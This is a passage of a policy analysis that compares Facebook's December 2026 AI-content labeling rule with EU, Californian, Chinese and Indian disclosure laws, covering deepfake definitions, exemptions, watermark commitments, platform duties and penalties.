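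Businesses have less freedom with pictures of their own products. The Commission counts an AI-generated product image as a deepfake if it can mislead customers about the product, for example by making the product look more appealing than it is. If the bakery's AI-generated cake looks better than any cake in the shop, the bakery would have to disclose the AI under both EU law and Facebook's rule.

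The Commission is also clearer than Meta about which viewers a picture must fool to count as a deepfake. Under the guidelines, deployers should consider everyone they can expect to see the content, including children, older people and people who know little about AI, rather than only an average viewer. Fooling just one of those groups may be enough. A public Facebook post can reach all of them, so a picture that most adults would recognize as artificial could still be a deepfake in the EU.

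### Personal posts and works of art

The Act's exemption for personal use covers many Facebook users. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. If the railway Page's owner runs it purely as a hobby, Article 50 doesn't require them to disclose the AI, although Facebook still requires the label.

The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity or acts in a business or freelance role. A hobbyist who joins Facebook's payment program and earns something every month would probably lose it. The Act can also apply to people outside the EU, because the Commission treats posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as foreseeing its use in the EU. The user in the Philippines who posted the fake Haifa video in 2025 could fall under the Act for posting a similar video today, if the Page provided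 a regular income. However, a European authority might not be able to collect a fine from an anonymous user in Manila.

The disclosure duty is lighter for a deepfake that is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. Its maker must still disclose the AI but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission excludes work whose nature the audience might misunderstand. An AI image that places a politician in a plainly comic scene to mock a policy can qualify. A realistic synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a sponsored product cannot, so Mia's pictures with a sponsor's suitcase would need the ordinary disclosure.

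EU law is stricter than Facebook's rule in one respect. It requires some disclosure for photorealistic satire even if everyone recognizes it as satire, while Facebook exempts clearly stylized work altogether.

### Whether Facebook's label is enough in the EU

The Commission says deployers can rely on a platform's labeling tool if the label is clear and distinguishable. The visible "AI content" label on an ordinary post probably meets this standard, so creators may not have to write their own notice in the picture.

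Labels inside menus probably don't meet the EU's requirement. The Commission gives information "hidden under layers of menu options" as an example of what people can easily miss. Meta's label for ads is often behind a menu, so an advertiser who shows a deepfake to people in the EU would be unwise to depend on it. The same problem affects AI-edited photographs if Meta still moves their automatic labels into the post's menu. An image can be a deepfake even if AI only altered it, and the Commission's examples include one that uses AI to put two real footballers in front of a stadium.

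### The code of practice and Meta's signature

Article 50 requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but does not name a technique. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a voluntary way to comply, with one section for developers and another for deployers. The code was finished in June 2026, and the Commission has since judged it adequate. Signing it doesn't prove compliance, but regulators will mainly check whether signatories keep their promises under the code. Companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they obey the Act.

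Meta signed only the section for developers, according to the list that the European Commission (2026) last updated on 18 November. The signature therefore covers content from Meta's own generative tools. Meta has committed itself to:

- marking images, video and audio with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, unless it can prove that another technique works as well
- preserving recognizable metadata, where technically feasible, when someone puts an already marked file into its AI tools
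- prohibiting users from intentionally removing or tampering with that metadata
- giving the public a free way to check for its marks

Meta had begun work on the last of these. Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of public policy in Europe, mentions a research demonstration of a tool that helps people find out whether an image came from Meta AI in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. Reinisch also warns that a growing number of labels and disclosures could overwhelm people.

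The code commits Facebook to much less as a platform. Bontcheva and her coauthors only "encourage" signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata on AI-generated content, and they define "encourage" to mean that the step is purely voluntary. Meta could keep every promise in the code while Facebook went on removing metadata from pictures made with other companies' tools. Signing the deployers' section would not have changed this, because Meta is not the deployer when a user makes a picture with another company's tool.

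Meta had refused to sign an earlier EU code for general-purpose AI models. PPC Land, a digital advertising trade publication, says there is no contradiction, because that code covered documentation, copyright and systemic risk rather than marking content.

Other companies' signatures may help Facebook more than Meta's own. Google and OpenAI have also signed the developers' section, so images from their tools should carry both metadata and a watermark, and Facebook may still detect the watermark if the metadata is removed. Signatories must offer a free detector that outside software developers can use. But the code guarantees unlimited free checks only to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, not to platforms. Facebook would need to check an enormous number of uploads, so it may have to negotiate access.

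Adobe, Canva and Midjourney were not on the November list. They must still obey the Act if they offer generative systems in the EU, but they may choose different marks. The code also encourages developers to record the type of edit their software made, such as removing an object. These records could help Facebook distinguish removing a speck of dust from adding an invented face, but keeping them is also voluntary.

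The code offers little help with detecting AI-generated files that carry no marks. Its drafters decided that forensic detection, which includes classifiers, was not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Facebook therefore can't count on the law to provide a reliable method for catching people who deliberately remove every mark.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places duties on Facebook itself. Facebook and Instagram are "very large online platforms" under this law, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the serious risks they pose to society, such as risks to elections, and take reasonable measures to reduce them.

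Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on realistic fakes as one possible way to reduce risk, along with an easy way for users to declare such content. It covers fakes made with any tool, not only AI, so it seems broader than Facebook's December penalty. But it does not require a label on every deepfake. The European Commission describes marking as a measure platforms "may adopt", and Facebook could argue that it reduces the risk in another way. If Facebook failed to reduce its risks adequately, the Commission could fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

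The DSA may matter more to creators when Facebook restricts a post by mistake. Under Article 17, a platform that limits a post's visibility for breaking its rules must give the user a specific reason and disclose whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives users in the EU at least six months to complain free of charge, and requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, which can't be made by automated means alone. A photographer in France whose photo of a real viaduct is mistaken for AI and no longer recommended therefore has a right to this review, whatever Meta offers elsewhere. The law sets no deadline in days, so the decision may come after the photo would have drawn most of its views.

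### California

As first passed, California's AI Transparency Act covered developers whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. These developers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. AB 853, an amendment signed in October 2025, postponed these duties from January to 2 August 2026.

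The amendment also extends the law to large platforms from 1 January 2027. A social network qualifies if it had more than two million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months, a threshold Facebook easily exceeds. These platforms must look for provenance data in widely adopted standard formats and tell users when that data reliably shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content. They must also let users inspect the available data and, where technically feasible, must not knowingly strip it.

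California's law goes beyond the December rule because it will entitle viewers in the state to details about the system used to make the picture, not just a short label. The law separates these details from data that could identify a person, which should avoid some of the privacy problems that Meta's researchers described.

AB 853 does not require Facebook to recognize AI content that has no provenance data, so Facebook is not responsible for missing a fake if someone removed the metadata before uploading it. The law also does not require users to declare anything when they post. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court treated one continuing failure as one violation a day, a full year would cost about $1.8 million, a negligible amount for Meta.

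For devices first produced for sale in California from 2028, camera makers must let buyers include provenance data in what they record. The photographer of the real viaduct could then offer better evidence in a review, if Facebook reads the data.

### China

China's labeling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and assign duties to everyone involved in producing and distributing AI-generated content. AI services must add hidden labels to files, and visible ones where the content could confuse the public. People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labeling function. The measures cover text, images, video, audio and virtual scenes, and the duty to declare has no exception for cartoons.

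Platforms must check each file's metadata and choose a label according to the evidence:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but a declaration from the user | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible AI label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

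China blocks Facebook, so the measures don't govern what Facebook's users see. But the three wordings address a weakness in Meta's approach. When Facebook has only weak evidence of AI use, it can attach a label that sounds certain, restrict the post, or do nothing. A "suspected" label would let viewers know about the doubt, and Facebook could still recommend the creator's posts. But putting this label on too many real photographs could weaken trust in all such labels.

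The measures set no fines of their own. Authorities punish violations under other laws and regulations, so the likely penalty for a missing label is harder to state than in the EU or California.

### India

India's rules come closest to Facebook's in what they cover, but require more from the platform. The government amended its rules for online services in February 2026, and the changes took effect on February 20. The amended rules define "synthetically generated information" as artificial or altered audio and visual content that depicts people or events in a way people are likely to find indistinguishable from reality. Routine edits such as color correction are exempt if they don't materially change the meaning.

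A social network with more than five million registered users in India must ask people, before they post, whether their content is synthetic. It must then use reasonable technical measures to check the answer. If the user says the content is synthetic, or the check shows that it is, the network must label it prominently. A draft from October 2025 would have required some visible labels to fill at least 10 percent of the picture, but the government dropped that figure.

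Suppose the railway Page's owner lives in Pune and answers that the steam train is real. If Facebook's software establishes that AI made the picture, Facebook must label it for everyone who sees it in India, even if the company has already removed it from recommendations.

A platform that violates the rules could lose its legal immunity for what users post. Meta could then face lawsuits or prosecution over the content itself, with consequences much harder to predict than a fixed fine. This risk applies when a platform knowingly allows, promotes or fails to act on unlabeled synthetic content, so a software error should not automatically count. Still, missing a fake is riskier for a platform than wrongly labeling a real photograph, so platforms may label too much.

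India's duty also covers video, which Meta could not yet label automatically in March. Courts will probably decide how much checking is "reasonable" when the technology is unreliable.

### How Facebook's rule compares

| Rule | Content covered | Who discloses | Must the platform detect AI? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, December 2026 | Realistic AI-generated images, video and audio | The person posting | Meta tries to, but promises no level of accuracy | Lost recommendations for the post, or for the account after repeated omissions |
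| EU AI Act | Deepfakes and some public-interest text | The developer marks the file; the professional user tells viewers | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; lower limit for small companies |
| EU Digital Services Act | Realistic fakes made with any tool | The platform, if it chooses this measure | Not expressly | Up to 6% of the platform's turnover |
| California | Images, video and audio that AI generated or substantially altered | The developer; large platforms from 2027 | Only standard provenance data | $5,000 per violation per day |
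| China | All AI-generated content, including text | The developer, the person posting and the platform | Yes, from metadata and other traces | Set by other laws |
| India | Realistic synthetic audio and visual content | The person posting declares; the platform labels | Yes, by checking declarations | Possible loss of the platform's immunity |

Facebook's rule covers people whom the European and Californian laws do not. A hobbyist in Spain has no duty under the AI Act, and one in Los Angeles has none under California's act, but Facebook can stop recommending their posts if they don't label AI-generated content. Meta can also act within hours, without identifying the person behind an account or going to court. None of these laws requires anything like the "AI-generated Page" label.

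Facebook's rule does less than Indian and Chinese law to inform people who see a fake from an account they follow, because those countries require platforms to label the AI-generated content they find. The rule also excludes text, while the EU's AI Act covers, for example, an AI-written article about a town council's decision if no human has reviewed it.

A creator who follows Facebook's rule can therefore still break the law, and breaking the rule is not always illegal. Someone who posts professionally in the EU has reason to check both that they added the label and that viewers can see it.

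### What Meta has said about its reasons

The EU's transition period for existing AI systems ended on 2 December 2026, the day Meta announced its rule. The shared date is weak evidence that the deadline prompted the rule. The deadline applied to the marks that developers put in their AI systems' output, while Meta's announcement covered what users declare and which posts Facebook recommends. The AI Act doesn't require platforms to stop recommending anything, and Meta did not limit its rule to Europe.

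The reasons reporters quoted from Meta concern viewers. Sunnetci describes the Instagram change as part of an effort to help people distinguish AI creations from genuine media, and Hutchinson reports that Facebook wanted the new Page label to be clearer. Neither attributes the change to a law. When Meta signed the code in July, Reinisch presented this as consistent with labeling work the company had begun in February 2024. New legal duties may still have influenced Meta's timing, but the Oversight Board's March request for published penalties would explain a rule like this one at least as well.
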